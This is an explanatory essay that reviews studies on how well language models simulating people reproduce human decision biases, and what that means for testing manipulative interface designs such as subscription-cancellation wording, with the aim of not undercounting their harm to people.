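Testing a manipulative system on real people is slow and may harm them. Researchers can instead test it on simulated people, such as the learner model that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on records of human choices. Instructing a language model to act as a participant is quicker, but the results are useful only if the model makes the same mistakes as people.

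In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict what people would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, and compared the predictions with records of real choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. The correlation between people's choices and the rule was 0.48. Results were similar when the models made the choices themselves as simulated participants.

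More capable models predicted more rational choices. The correlation between their predictions and the payoff rule was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B and 0.80 for the larger Llama-3-70B. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to the choices real people make.

Removing the step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem. The models' answers became noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely, which is a different mistake from the one people make.

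Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 choices that someone else had made and asked how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular item. When the items were sweets, GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.97 with human judgements. People assume that others choose rationally, and the models made much the same assumption. A human reviewer might therefore find a simulated customer convincing because the reviewer and the model both expect customers to be more rational than real customers are.

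This means manipulation tests may undercount manipulation. A simulated customer who carefully compares $8 with $10 will cancel on both screens, so a developer would conclude that the loss wording is harmless. The test would assume rationality through the simulated customer, even if the developer never explicitly assumed it. Liu and colleagues warn against basing policies or experiments on simulated choices, but they tested gambles, not wording, so their results don't show how large this error would be.

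### Simulated users with too much bias

Later work shows that the error can also go in the opposite direction. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) first measured biases in 1,648 people who talked to a chatbot. Each person answered one of six classic decision problems. Three tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the existing option. Before the problem, some people answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to compare and remember a series of linked details.

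The harder conversation strengthened two of the three framing effects. On a problem about risky choices, the effect rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on Cohen's h, which compares two proportions. An effect of 0.73 could mean that 32% of people chose an option under one framing and 68% under the other. Status quo bias was clear in two of the three problems that tested it, but the harder conversation didn't change it. Mental load can therefore make people easier to influence through some biases but not others, and a single fatigue parameter would miss that difference.

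Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to make the same decision. They counted each pairing of a problem with a kind of conversation as one case. With a minimal instruction to act as a research participant, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether there was a significant bias in 9 of 12 cases. It showed a bias in all six cases where people did, and in three where they didn't.

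The effect sizes were much less accurate. On the risky-choice problem after the harder conversation, GPT-4.1 produced an effect of 2.45, compared with 0.73 for people. These are roughly equivalent to shifts from 3% to 97% and from 32% to 68%, respectively. One likely reason is that Pilli and Nallur set the models to avoid random variation, so simulated participants in the same group tended to give the same answer. In the subscription example, raising β from 0.2 to 2 would increase the effect of the loss wording from 37 points to 98, even though the bias would be no stronger.

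Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to biases reduced its score to 7 out of 12, because it then showed biases in five of the six cases where people had none. The instruction did bring it closer to the way mental load changed people's choices, but the match was only marginally significant and based on six problems. Replacing participants' replies with random text barely affected prediction accuracy, which suggests that the models learned little about each person from their replies.

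A newer model isn't necessarily a better substitute for people. GPT-5 matched the human results in only 4 of 12 cases with the minimal instruction. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced language models give more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but that advanced large models often answer rationally on tasks about beliefs. Simulated users built on such models might respond to some kinds of framing but not to misleading patterns of evidence that would fool a person.

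The choice of language model used to simulate people could reverse a result. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted the same behavioural model to people and to several language models. Some language models avoided risk more than people did, while others strongly sought it. A sales tactic that works by making an offer look safe might therefore succeed with one set of simulated users and fail with another.

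A developer can check simulated users by first giving them screens for which human results exist, including some that had no effect on people. Matching those results would still be limited evidence about a new tactic, because classic problems like those Pilli and Nallur used are common in the text that language models learn from. Tactics that an algorithm discovers by practising on simulated users need particular caution, since they may exploit quirks of the simulation. Simulations can also understate a tactic's effect on people. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary would have looked nearly harmless in tests using only simulated Q-learners.
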